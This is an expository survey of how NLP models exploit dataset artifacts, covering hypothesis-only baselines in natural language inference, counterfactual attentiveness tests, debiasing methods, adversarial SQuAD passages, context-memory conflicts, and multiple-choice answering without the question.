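All the open-source models were also sensitive to the order of the rules on more than half of the reshuffled problems, although the order makes no logical difference. The perfect scores show that at least two current models can reason correctly with "not" when given its exact meaning, but they come from problems of fixed complexity, so they don't rule out failures on larger ones.

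Models do less well on ordinary questions. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, models often kept the answer "Madrid" after someone inserted "not" into the question. The results also differed between question sources. On one set of reasoning questions, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its originally correct answer in 67% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 39%. On another, the figures were 35% and 32%.

Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four smaller open models to find out why. In these models, negation weakened the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that favour a particular substitute of the right type, such as "Paris" for a capital city. People seem instead to recall the original answer and then exclude it. The models' method usually gives a correct answer if the original one is suppressed strongly enough. It often fails when the model was very confident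 of the original answer, or when the favoured substitute is itself the answer to avoid, as when a model that favours "Paris" is asked for a city that is not the capital of France.

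## Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

A program that reads only the hypothesis can use every "not" and "nobody" in it, along with anything else that workers tended to write under one label. Gururangan and colleagues measured how well such a program can predict the label. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses the words and adjacent word pairs in a text, on the hypotheses and labels of SNLI and MultiNLI, without the premises.

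| Test set | fastText, hypothesis only | Always guessing the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as the training data | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 52.3% | 35.2% |

Part of the signal comes from length. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers' habits explain some of this, but longer sentences from any source also usually claim more, so fewer premises entail them.

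Gururangan and colleagues then called a test pair "easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly and "hard" if it hadn't. They trained three neural models on both the premise and the hypothesis, and the best scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis. The 72.7% is also evidence that the model used the premise. fastText gets every hard pair wrong by definition, so a model that had learned only the same cues would have scored close to zero on those pairs.

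### Ten datasets

In SNLI and MultiNLI, people wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural hypothesis-only model on these two datasets and on eight others whose hypotheses were produced in other ways.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote them for a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | People wrote them for a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
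| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Programs that generate likely facts | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SICK | Rules that rewrite existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Add-one RTE | Adding or removing one adjective | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR | Templates about the people and things in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Replacing a word with a possible paraphrase | 61.1% | 57.5% |
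| DPR | Replacing a pronoun with a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model outperformed a baseline that always guesses the most common label by 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI, but did no better than the baseline on four of the other eight datasets. This suggests that writing hypotheses to fit a given label is a large part of the problem. Dataset size may also matter, because the four datasets with no gain have 10,000 pairs or fewer, while the other six have at least 25,000. The model may have had too few examples in the smaller datasets to find a weaker signal.

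SPR is the main exception. Its templates produce hypotheses that some participant in an event was aware, sentient or in motion, and no crowdworker chose the wording to suit a label. For "sentient", the model was right 94% of the time, compared with 76% for always giving the most common answer. It correctly classified experts as sentient and campaigns as not sentient, but it failed on subjects like "Each side", where a reader needs the premise to tell who is meant.

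The smaller gain on FN+ comes from a flaw in the data. Bad paraphrases often leave ungrammatical sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 and found that 88% of the hypotheses the model correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

DPR shows that a low score can mislead as well, because the hypothesis can contain information that the model fails to use. One premise is "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis replaces "they" with "dogs". A person who saw only the hypothesis could reconstruct the premise and judge whether the replacement makes sense. Poliak and colleagues note that this design ought to favour a hypothesis-only model, yet theirs scored no better than chance.

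### "In principle impossible"

*PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model could still predict the label from the hypothesis alone on newer datasets. The language model RoBERTa-large scored 71.6% on SNLI and about 60% on MultiNLI. A Chinese version of BERT scored 61.5% on OCNLI, a Chinese dataset. On ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model, RoBERTa-large scored 48.2%, which is 15 points better than always guessing the most common label. It did worst on a dataset of SNLI pairs that people had edited to change the label, scoring 39.0% when guessing the most common label would score 33.9%. That dataset has only 8,300 training pairs, so again the model had less to learn from.

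Saxon and colleagues describe predicting the relation between two texts from one of them as "something that should in principle be impossible". This is false of entailment, because some hypotheses have the same label whatever the premise is. Under strict logic, every premise entails "All triangles have three sides". If entailment instead requires the premise to raise the hypothesis's probability, no premise entails it. Poliak and colleagues cite a way around this from Glickman and Dagan, who held that textual entailment is relevant only for hypotheses that are not already facts about the world. This excludes hypotheses such as "Paris is the capital of France".

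Sentences like these are rare among photo captions, so they can't account for much of the 67%. The claim makes better sense as a rule for building datasets. If every hypothesis appeared equally often with each label, nobody could do better than chance without the premise. This requirement is stricter than single-feature independence because it applies to the whole hypothesis, not just to each word.

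A dataset in which the hypothesis alone didn't predict the label would have an odd mix of premises. To balance "The man is two hundred years old", someone would have to write as many premises that make it true as premises that make it false. A model trained on this dataset would learn nothing from the hypothesis alone, so it wouldn't learn that people don't live for two hundred years.

### Plausible and implausible hypotheses

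World knowledge more often affects the label when the hypothesis is merely likely or unlikely. How much it should affect the label depends on the definition of entailment, and the size of the difference can be calculated.

The *odds* of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The *likelihood ratio* of a premise is how many times more probable the premise is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule,

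odds after the premise = odds before the premise × likelihood ratio

Suppose it rains on half of days in Bergen and 5% of days in Cairo, and in both cities a person is ten times as likely to come indoors with a wet coat on a rainy day as on a dry one. The premise is that a woman in the city has just come in with a wet coat. The last row adds a hypothesis that the wet coat makes less likely.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Likelihood ratio | Probability after | At least 0.9? | Did it rise? |
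|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained in Bergen today. | 0.50 | 10 | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| It rained in Cairo today. | 0.05 | 10 | 0.34 | No | Yes |
| The sun shone in Cairo today. | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.90 | Yes | No |

If entailment requires a probability of at least 0.9, the premise entails rain in Bergen but not in Cairo, although the evidence is equally strong in both. For Cairo to meet that threshold, the likelihood ratio would have to be at least 171. A model could then predict the label fairly well from the city's name, even in a dataset whose writers had no habits. Under the counterfactual criterion, the city is not a spurious cue, because replacing "Bergen" with "Cairo" in both texts changes the correct label.

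If entailment only requires the premise to make the hypothesis more probable, the premise entails rain in both cities. Swapping the city names doesn't change the label, so a model that uses the names to predict the label is relying on a spurious cue.

The sunshine example is awkward for the 0.9 threshold. The wet coat lowers the probability of sunshine only from 0.95 to just over 0.90, so the premise would still "entail" sunshine, as would an irrelevant premise. Most people would reject both results, which is a good reason to require both a high final probability and some contribution from the premise. With both requirements, the city's name still matters for the two hypotheses about rain.

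JOCI comes closest to a graded definition among the datasets Poliak and colleagues tested. Its annotators rated how likely each hypothesis was, given the premise, on a scale from impossible to very likely. Poliak and colleagues treated the top rating as entailment, the bottom one as contradiction and the rest as neutral. A hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline by only about five points on JOCI. That may mean plausibility matters little in practice, or that some 30,000 training pairs were too few for the model to learn which hypotheses were plausible.

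*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) also studies *defeasible* inference, which is closely related to the definition based on rising probability, alongside ordinary NLI. In one example, the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, the hypothesis is that he is eating, and the update is that he is browsing a menu. The task is to decide whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. The hypothesis's initial plausibility should not matter, yet a model that saw only the update chose correctly 65% of the time, about 15 points above chance. People wrote the updates on request, so their writing habits still gave clues to the label despite the better definition.

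A researcher could separate plausibility from annotators' habits in SNLI by asking people how likely each hypothesis is to be true of an unseen photograph, then measuring how much of fastText's accuracy these ratings can reproduce. "The man is sleeping" should get a middling rating, so its strong link with contradiction would have to come mostly from habit.

### The hypothesis is not a single cue

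"Hypothesis-only" describes what a model is allowed to read, not a property of the text that someone could change. Researchers have studied it with several edits, illustrated here with the SNLI pair about a man inspecting a uniform. The edited sentences are invented.

| What changes | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | The man is sleeping. | Contradiction |
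| The premise, to a relevant one | A man is dozing on a bench. | The man is sleeping. | Entailment |
| The premise, to an unrelated one | Two buses are parked outside a station. | The man is sleeping. | Neutral |
| The hypothesis's wording | A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | The man has dozed off. | Contradiction |
| The hypothesis's claim | A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | The man is awake. | Entailment |

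Only rewording the hypothesis while preserving its label tests whether a model relies on a habit of the writers. If the model's prediction depends on the word "sleeping", it has used a spurious cue. Changing the claim changes the label, so the prediction should change too. Plausibility can't be changed separately, because making the hypothesis more or less likely requires changing the claim.

Swapping the premise can show whether the model uses the premise when the correct label depends on it. The swap can't show that any cue in the hypothesis is spurious, because it leaves those cues unchanged.

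### Do models that see both texts ignore the premise?

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model *could* label many pairs correctly without the premise. To test whether models do this, Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa-base on SNLI with both texts (91% accuracy) and separately on hypotheses alone (70%). They then selected test pairs that were easy for the hypothesis-only model or for a simple word-count model that saw both texts, since these pairs were likely to contain artifacts.

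They rewrote the premise of each pair so that a different label became correct. For example, one hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise contradicts this because she is walking the ox through a lush green field. In the edited premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara. One researcher made the edits, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended label. Their agreement was substantial (kappa = 0.78). The table gives the accuracy of the model trained on both premise and hypothesis, with 50 pairs in each cell.

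| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A model that didn't use the premise would have given the same answer as before and got nearly all of these edits wrong. The word-count model scored 16%. On 300 similar edits to the defeasible task, RoBERTa scored about 75%.

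Srikanth and Rudinger describe RoBERTa's accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. Even allowing for the small sample, the true accuracy is unlikely to be above 57%. A likely explanation is that neutral hypotheses usually contain an extra detail, such as a purpose, and RoBERTa has learned to treat such details as unsupported, even when the new premise supplies them. So the model can override the cue in the hypothesis, but less reliably for some labels than others.

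In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced this handwork with random swaps. They gave each hypothesis the premise from another pair, which usually makes the two texts unrelated and the correct label neutral, or "not entailed" in datasets with two labels. They kept only the pairs to which the model had originally given some other label, and tried five random premises for each. *Attentiveness* is the percentage of these swaps that changed the model's answer.

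| Model | RTE | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.8% | 74.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 100% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa-large | 100% | 68.6% |
| T5-large | 100% | 71.5% |
| Flan-T5-base | 99.9% | 81.8% |

The lowest score on MultiNLI was 46.9%, for a version of T5. That model gave the same answer more than half the time after the premise was replaced with an unrelated one.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that attentiveness depends mainly on the data. On RTE, where hypothesis-only models do about ten points better than always guessing the most common label, models are almost perfectly attentive. On MultiNLI, the hypothesis-only advantage reaches 26 points and attentiveness is much lower. The pattern does not hold across tasks, since models for reading comprehension were attentive even where a partial input predicted the answer well. Some of the difference between RTE and MultiNLI may also come from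 their labels. RTE has no separate label for contradiction, so the test only checks whether a model stops predicting entailment. On MultiNLI, the model also has to stop predicting contradiction, and it can easily label two unrelated sentences a contradiction if it treats them as describing the same scene.

That assumption is why SNLI is missing from their results. When they inspected 50 swapped pairs from SNLI, "neutral" was correct for only 70%. One pair combined a premise about a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard with a hypothesis about a person in a hat walking over rough terrain. Under SNLI's convention, both sentences describe the same person, so they contradict each other. A random swap is therefore a fair test only under a convention that allows the two texts to be about different things.

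One simple kind of model would produce both studies' results, even though they seem to disagree. Suppose a model starts with a guess based on the hypothesis, say an 80% chance of contradiction, and then revises it using the premise. A premise that clearly supports the hypothesis will override the guess, as in most of Srikanth and Rudinger's edits. An unrelated premise gives no reason to revise it, so the model still answers "contradiction". Such a model does use the premise, but it is wrong to keep its guess when the premise is unrelated, because MultiNLI's instructions make neutral the right answer in that case.

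Elazar and colleagues corrected this by training on swapped pairs labelled neutral. T5-large's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 89.3%. However, the model may have learned only that texts with no words in common are neutral. Elazar and colleagues warn that a model relying on overlap would do well on their test.

### Blank premises and hard pairs

A quicker test is to take a model trained on both texts and delete the premise from its input. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) did this on MultiNLI and found that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet scored between 35% and 36%, the same as always guessing the most common label. The paper treats this as a sign that the models do not exploit artifacts. Elazar and colleagues object that a model trained on pairs was never given an input without a premise,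 so its answer may result from the unfamiliar format.

Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, used "Something is happening" as the premise instead of leaving it empty. This sentence supports almost no hypothesis and rules out almost none, so a perfect model would answer "neutral" and match the original label about a third of the time. A RoBERTa model trained for NLI matched that label for 51.4% of the easy hypotheses and 28.1% of the hard ones. So the model does guess from the hypothesis when the premise is uninformative, as the random swaps also suggest.

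They also tested models on the original pairs, with 276 easy and 285 hard hypotheses from SNLI.

| Model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for NLI | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 85.6% |

Researchers often interpret a gap like this as reliance on artifacts. But GPT-4o also shows a gap, although Ignatev and colleagues did not train it on SNLI. Its earlier training data may have included the dataset. The hard pairs may also contain more wrong labels, because a hypothesis-only classifier is unlikely to guess a label that doesn't fit the pair.

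Suppose 5% of the official labels are wrong and the classifier matches a quarter of those. If it matches the official label on 67% of all pairs, about 2% of the easy pairs will have wrong labels, compared with 11% of the hard ones. A model that understood every pair perfectly would score about 98% on the easy pairs and 89% on the hard ones. With these invented numbers, the gap is almost as large as GPT-4o's, even though the model uses no artifacts.

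Saxon and colleagues tried a more direct comparison, counting how often a model that sees both texts gives the same answer as one that sees only the hypothesis. They conclude that full models use the leaked information to "cheat", but the counts are hard to trust. They report that the two models agreed on 32.5% of the pairs in one MultiNLI test set. Yet the full model was right on 88.3% of those pairs and the hypothesis-only model on 59.8%, so both must have been right, and therefore agreed, on at least 48%.

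### Hypotheses that a language model already believes

A large language model may also label a hypothesis as entailed because the same claim appeared many times in its training data. For example, it could label "Paris is the capital of France" as entailed by a premise about a bus timetable. This is an error unless the definition of entailment allows the premise to contribute nothing. It is certainly an error for anyone who wants to know whether a particular document supports a claim.

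Elazar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence with their random swaps. They tested a version of GPT-3 on MultiNLI without further training, giving it either no worked examples or a few in the prompt.

| Worked examples per label | Attentiveness of GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| One | 66.0% |
| Two | 62.5% |
| Three | 62.0% |

GPT-3's ordinary accuracy rose with more examples while its attentiveness fell. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized MultiNLI's labels, which would help on the original pairs but not on the swapped ones. Memorization alone doesn't explain why GPT-3 was so attentive without examples, unless the examples helped it recognize the dataset. The examples may instead have made it more likely to predict "entailment" or "contradiction". Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model trained on many tasks with instructions, had attentiveness near 99% with or without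 an example.

None of these results isolates belief, because randomly swapping the premise can't show whether a model recognizes the hypothesis as true or picks up on cues in its wording. A better test would pair the same irrelevant premise with "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France". The wording is nearly identical, so a model that accepts the first and rejects the second must be using what it believes about France.

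### Removing the direct path

Some debiasing methods start from a causal graph in which the hypothesis influences the answer both directly and indirectly, through the model's comparison of it with the premise. In *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning*, Tian, Cao and colleagues (2022) treat bias as a direct causal effect and remove it when the model makes a prediction, keeping only the indirect effect. They report better results than earlier methods on test sets designed to expose known biases, with no loss on the original data.

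The basic idea is easy to see with odds. Suppose a model puts the odds of contradiction at 9 to 1 after reading both texts, and at 4 to 1 after reading only the hypothesis. Dividing one by the other leaves 2.25 to 1, which is what the premise contributed. (Tian and colleagues' own calculation need not take this form.)

The same division on the wet-coat example gives a likelihood ratio of 10 for both Bergen and Cairo. A method that removes the direct path will therefore treat rain in the two cities alike, as the definition based on rising probability requires. Under a 0.9 threshold, however, the method discards information that the correct label depends on. The graph thus encodes the semantic claim that a hypothesis should affect the label only through its relation to the premise. This claim also has exceptions in strict logic, where "All triangles have three sides" determines the label by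 itself.

The claim is close enough to the truth to be useful for SNLI, because most of what the hypothesis reveals seems to come from annotators' habits, such as writing about sleep. It would be a mistake for SPR, because removing everything the hypothesis alone reveals would also remove the knowledge that experts are sentient.

The same correlation could come from a different causal graph. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) suggests that selection bias in preparing the datasets may have produced the correlation. If so, the task needs no direct arrow from the hypothesis to the label. Certain combinations are too common in the sample, and the natural remedy is to give them less weight in training. When a writer composes the hypothesis to fit an assigned label, the arrow runs from the label to the hypothesis.

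*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* uses weights of this kind. It gives each SNLI training pair a smaller weight the more confident a hypothesis-only model is about it, and doesn't multiply two models' predictions as the title suggests. One pair it counts as a strong artifact has the premise "A person is sleeping" and the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping". The word "nobody" is enough to guess the label, but the pair is also a contradiction under every definition, and a model has to learn why. The paper lists a weight of about 0.3 for such pairs and 2.7 for pairs whose label depends more on the premise.

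With this weighting, accuracy on SNLI fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%. Agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%, which the paper presents as reduced reliance on bias. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. Only the lower figure is compatible with 45.0% agreement, because models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of the pairs.

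Even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the hypothesis-only model was right, which is 45.8% of the time. We would therefore expect agreement of about 45.0% from a model that understood every pair, but a model could also reach it by making different mistakes. Accuracy on the pairs that the hypothesis-only model gets wrong would be more informative, if someone checked their labels first.

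## Overlap, answer type and prior knowledge in question answering

In question answering, the answer is usually a name, a date or a phrase, so there is no short list of labels that a word like "not" could predict. Models can still find answers through shortcuts, such as picking a phrase of the right type near words from the question, repeating an answer learned in training, or choosing from a list of options without using the question.

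### Matching words and the type of answer

In reading comprehension, a system receives a passage and a question about it. The best-known dataset is SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built by asking crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of text in the passage, so a system only has to select it. The usual F1 score gives partial credit for words that the chosen answer shares with the correct one.

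One SQuAD question is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?". The passage lists Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) pointed out in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* that a reader can find the answer with a simple rule, by choosing a phrase of the type the question calls for that is close to the question's important words. "When" calls for a time, and the dates beside the church's name, 1688–1692, are the answer.

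The edited questions below are invented. The passage stays the same throughout.

| What changes | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church? | 1688–1692 |
| The type of answer | How long did building activity last on St. Kazimierz Church? | About four years |
| The building | When did building activity occur on Wilanow Palace? | 1677–1696 |
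| Most of the shared words | In which years did people work on the church named after St. Casimir? | 1688–1692 |

Answer type is not a spurious cue, because changing "when" to "how long" changes the answer. Only a time can answer a "when" question, but the passage contains three pairs of dates, and the type does not help a reader choose among them. Answer type is therefore necessary but not sufficient, like "not" in Joshi and colleagues' analysis.

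As in NLI, only part of overlap affects the answer. The answer depends on which building the question is about, but not on how many words the question shares with the passage, as the last row shows.

Weissenborn and colleagues built models around the rule to test how well it could perform. The simplest scored every phrase of up to ten words by how well it fitted the expected answer type and how many of the question's words appeared near it. It reached an F1 of 56.2, compared with 51.0 for an earlier baseline with many handcrafted features. A network that processes words in order scored 58.2, which rose to 71.8 when they marked the passage words that also appeared in the question. Their finished model, FastQA, reached 77.1 on the official test set, when the best single system on the leaderboard had 77.9.

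They also read a sample of FastQA's answers. Of the 50 correct answers, 44 fit the rule, and 35 of the 55 mistakes came from applying it too simply. They concluded that FastQA, and probably other models of the time, had mostly learned the rule. The 44 correct answers are weak evidence for this, because correct answers nearly always have the right type and often appear near the question's words, so a careful reader's answers would fit the rule too.

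FastQA's mistakes are more informative. It gave the wrong date for Fresno's record low temperature when the passage had separate dates for the record high and the record low. When asked which religion the Yuan discouraged to support Buddhism, it answered "Tibetan", from a mention of Tibetan Buddhism, instead of "Taoism".

### Adding a sentence that fits the rule

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models by adding to the end of the passage a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it, so the correct answer stayed the same. Their program replaced names and numbers in the question with similar ones and swapped other words for their opposites. It then chose a fake answer of the same type as the real one and combined it with the altered question to form a statement. For example, it turned "What ABC division handles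 domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that was still ungrammatical or contradicted the real answer.

Adding a sentence leaves the original passage intact, so the correct answer stays the same. One passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading model answered Dean instead of Elway.

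| F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions | Original passage | One added sentence, chosen at random | The most harmful of up to five added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison because taking the worst of five attempts penalizes anyone who makes an occasional slip, which explains much of the fall in the human score. With one random sentence, the models lost about 29 points and people lost about three. The models' figure in the middle column is calculated from their individual scores.

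Jia and Liang call the models' weakness *overstability*. The models treated two sentences as equivalent when a small change had given them different meanings. For example, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" shares many words with a question about where Tesla moved in 1880, but it is about a different person and year. Image classifiers often fail in the opposite way, changing their answer when someone adds noise too faint to see.

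The added sentences match both the question's words and the answer's type, so the main experiment can't separate the two cues. A fake answer of the wrong type would have helped. A further test on four models gives some indication of how much overlap matters. The researchers searched for ten-word strings, mostly gibberish, that would reduce performance the most. F1 fell from 75.7 to 46.1 when the strings contained only common English words, and to 6.7 when they could also contain words from the question. Overlap clearly mattered a lot, but more than 40% of the larger drop occurred without deliberate use of the question's words.

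### What tests with half the input miss

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the idea behind hypothesis-only models to reading comprehension. They made the question useless by assigning questions to passages at random while keeping each passage with its answer. They made the passage useless by replacing it with a random one, or with gibberish that had the possible answers scattered through it. The table gives some of their results, as F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets.

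| Dataset | What the model has to find | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | A verb missing from the sentence that follows 20 sentences of a story | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Who-did-What | A person's name missing from the first sentence of a news article | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | A name missing from a news highlight, with all names disguised | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
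| SQuAD | The phrase in the passage that answers the question | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, each question is a sentence with a gap, and grammar and ordinary sense often narrow down the missing verb. A model that uses only that sentence is doing what a good reader might do to fill the gap, but the dataset is then a poor test of whether the model understands the 20 sentences before it. For Who-did-What, Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorize facts about particular people. The CNN dataset disguises names to prevent this.

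Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD unusually well designed because neither the question nor the passage is much use alone. A year earlier, Jia and Liang had shown that adding one misleading sentence to the passage was enough to fool models on it. These results are compatible because, as in NLI, a model that sees only one of the two texts can't use the words they share. A low score with partial input therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut that needs both texts.

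The score of 4.0 may also understate how much a model can infer from the question. For that test, Kaushik and Lipton scattered the answers to a passage's questions among random words. A model that used "when" to pick out a date from those words should often have been right, so their model probably did not even use the answer type.

### When the only date is enough

In the original SQuAD, the passage always contains the answer. If a passage mentions only one date and the question begins with "when", a reader who knows this can validly infer that the date is the answer without understanding the sentence around it.

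SQuAD 2.0, a later version, adds questions that the passage does not answer, for which the correct response is "no answer", so the inference no longer holds. If the question asks when a church burned down and the passage gives only its opening date, 1692, the reader should not answer "1692". The same cue is therefore legitimate under the original version's rules but spurious under those of SQuAD 2.0, even though both versions test reading comprehension.

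Elazar and colleagues extended their random swaps to SQuAD 2.0 and two similar datasets, DuoRC and NewsQA, using "no answer" as the expected output for swapped pairs. They checked some of these pairs by hand and found that "no answer" was correct for 98% to 100% of them. Models usually gave that output. But, as in NLI, a model that relied on overlap would also pass this test. A harder version would use a passage that mentions the same people or places but doesn't answer the question.

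Word matching is easier to justify in a search tool that only has to show someone the most promising paragraph. Shared words are good evidence of where to look, and the person can check whether the paragraph answers the question. Weissenborn and colleagues note that older question-answering systems often had a similar rule written into them.

### What a model already believes

Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the value of default answers with the question "Who is the president of the U.S.?". When they wrote in 2022, the sensible answer without context was Joe Biden. With the context "the year 2019" it was Donald Trump, and with the first season of the television drama *The West Wing* it was Josiah Bartlet. A model needs a default to answer the question without context, but it would get the other two cases wrong if it had learned only "president means Biden".

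They argue that people leave out most of what they mean, citing an estimate that texts state only 12% of the information they convey. Listeners have to use general knowledge to guess the most probable context. These default assumptions can sometimes be wrong. For example, most people are happy to receive a gift, but someone may be disappointed by a particular gift.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also want models to be able to decline to answer or ask for clarification, but they give no rule for when a model should do so instead of using a default. Asking "Which year do you mean?" in response to the plain question about the president would usually be tiresome.

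Adding or changing a passage tests whether a model relies too much on its default. The correct answer depends on whether the question is about what the passage says or what is true. The passages below are invented, apart from the television drama.

| Passage supplied with the question | Correct answer if the task is to report the passage | Correct answer if the task is to say what is true in 2026 |
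|---|---|---|
| A bus timetable | No answer | Donald Trump |
| A news report from 2022 about President Biden | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |
| A script from *The West Wing* | Josiah Bartlet | Donald Trump |
| A reliable report that someone else took office this morning | The new president | The new president |

If the task is to report the passage, prior belief should never decide the answer. If the task is to say what is true, prior belief is the right guide in the first three rows but not in the last. The belief also has to be current. A model that learned its facts in 2022 would still answer "Joe Biden" if given no passage.

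Suppose a researcher replaces Biden's name in the 2022 report with that of a senator. The model's answer should change if its task is to report what is in the passage, but not if its task is to give the true answer. The same edit therefore tests sensitivity in the first case and invariance in the second. Researchers need to specify the task before they can judge whether the percentage of changed answers is good or bad.

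### How much it should take to change a default

Even when the task is to say what is true, a model should give up some defaults more easily than others. The rule of odds from the wet-coat example applies here. Suppose each of two reports is 500 times as likely to appear if its claim is true as if it is false. The first says that a country has a new president, and the model assigns a 2% probability to this having happened since its training ended. The second says that France has moved its capital from Paris, and the model assigns this a probability of one in a million.

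| Claim in the report | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The country has a new president | 2% | 91% |
| France has a new capital | 0.0001% | 0.05% |

The model should accept the first report and reject the second, although both are equally good evidence. A model that always followed the passage, or always followed its memory, would get one of them wrong.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) makes a related distinction between stable facts and those that change over time or are in dispute. Training text includes both old and new reports, so it contains contradictory statements about changeable facts, and a model may be uncertain about them before it reads any passage. The paper calls this an intra-memory conflict and measures it by how much the meaning of the model's answers varies. A context-memory conflict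 arises when a passage contradicts what the model has learned.

Measurements of context-memory conflicts vary enormously. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects several that seem to contradict each other.

| Study, as the paper summarizes it | What the model was given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, 2021 | A passage with one name substituted for another | The model kept its remembered answer 47% of the time |
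| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | 50 to 100 passages | It gave a memorized answer less than 3.6% of the time |
| Xie and colleagues, 2024 | A fluent passage supporting a different answer | It followed the passage 96% of the time |

The paper attributes the difference between 47% and 96% to the quality of the evidence. This is plausible because replacing one name can leave other details in the passage that identify the original person. But the two studies are three years apart, so differences between the models may also have contributed.

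Whether a model should follow a passage depends on the task. In a 2025 study that the paper cites, GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly when the task called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt also contained a plausible passage that conflicted with that knowledge. Following the passage would have been correct if the task had asked what the passage said.

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers from the passage or from memory. Early work found that some attention heads, which are small components that move information between words, favoured the passage and others favoured memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that later work found heads switching roles when the degree of conflict between passage and memory changed slightly. Adjusting one head is therefore an unreliable way to make a model follow the passage.

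### Answering without the question

A model can sometimes choose the correct option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave language models only the options, after a few worked examples, and found that they beat a majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. Larger models tended to do better. The paper treated these results as a sign that the models might be using artifacts. The models might instead be using abduction, or inference to the best explanation, to work out the missing question from the options.

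In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) investigated how models answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. They tested 12 language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered with the full question and with only the options, both directly and after writing out its reasoning.

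All the models scored well above chance without the question. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where random guessing would give about 25%. Reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark without the question, compared with at least 25 when the question was included. Increasing the amount of reasoning made little difference without the question. On SuperGPQA, a few models that answered directly did about as well without the question as with it, but reasoning widened the gap.

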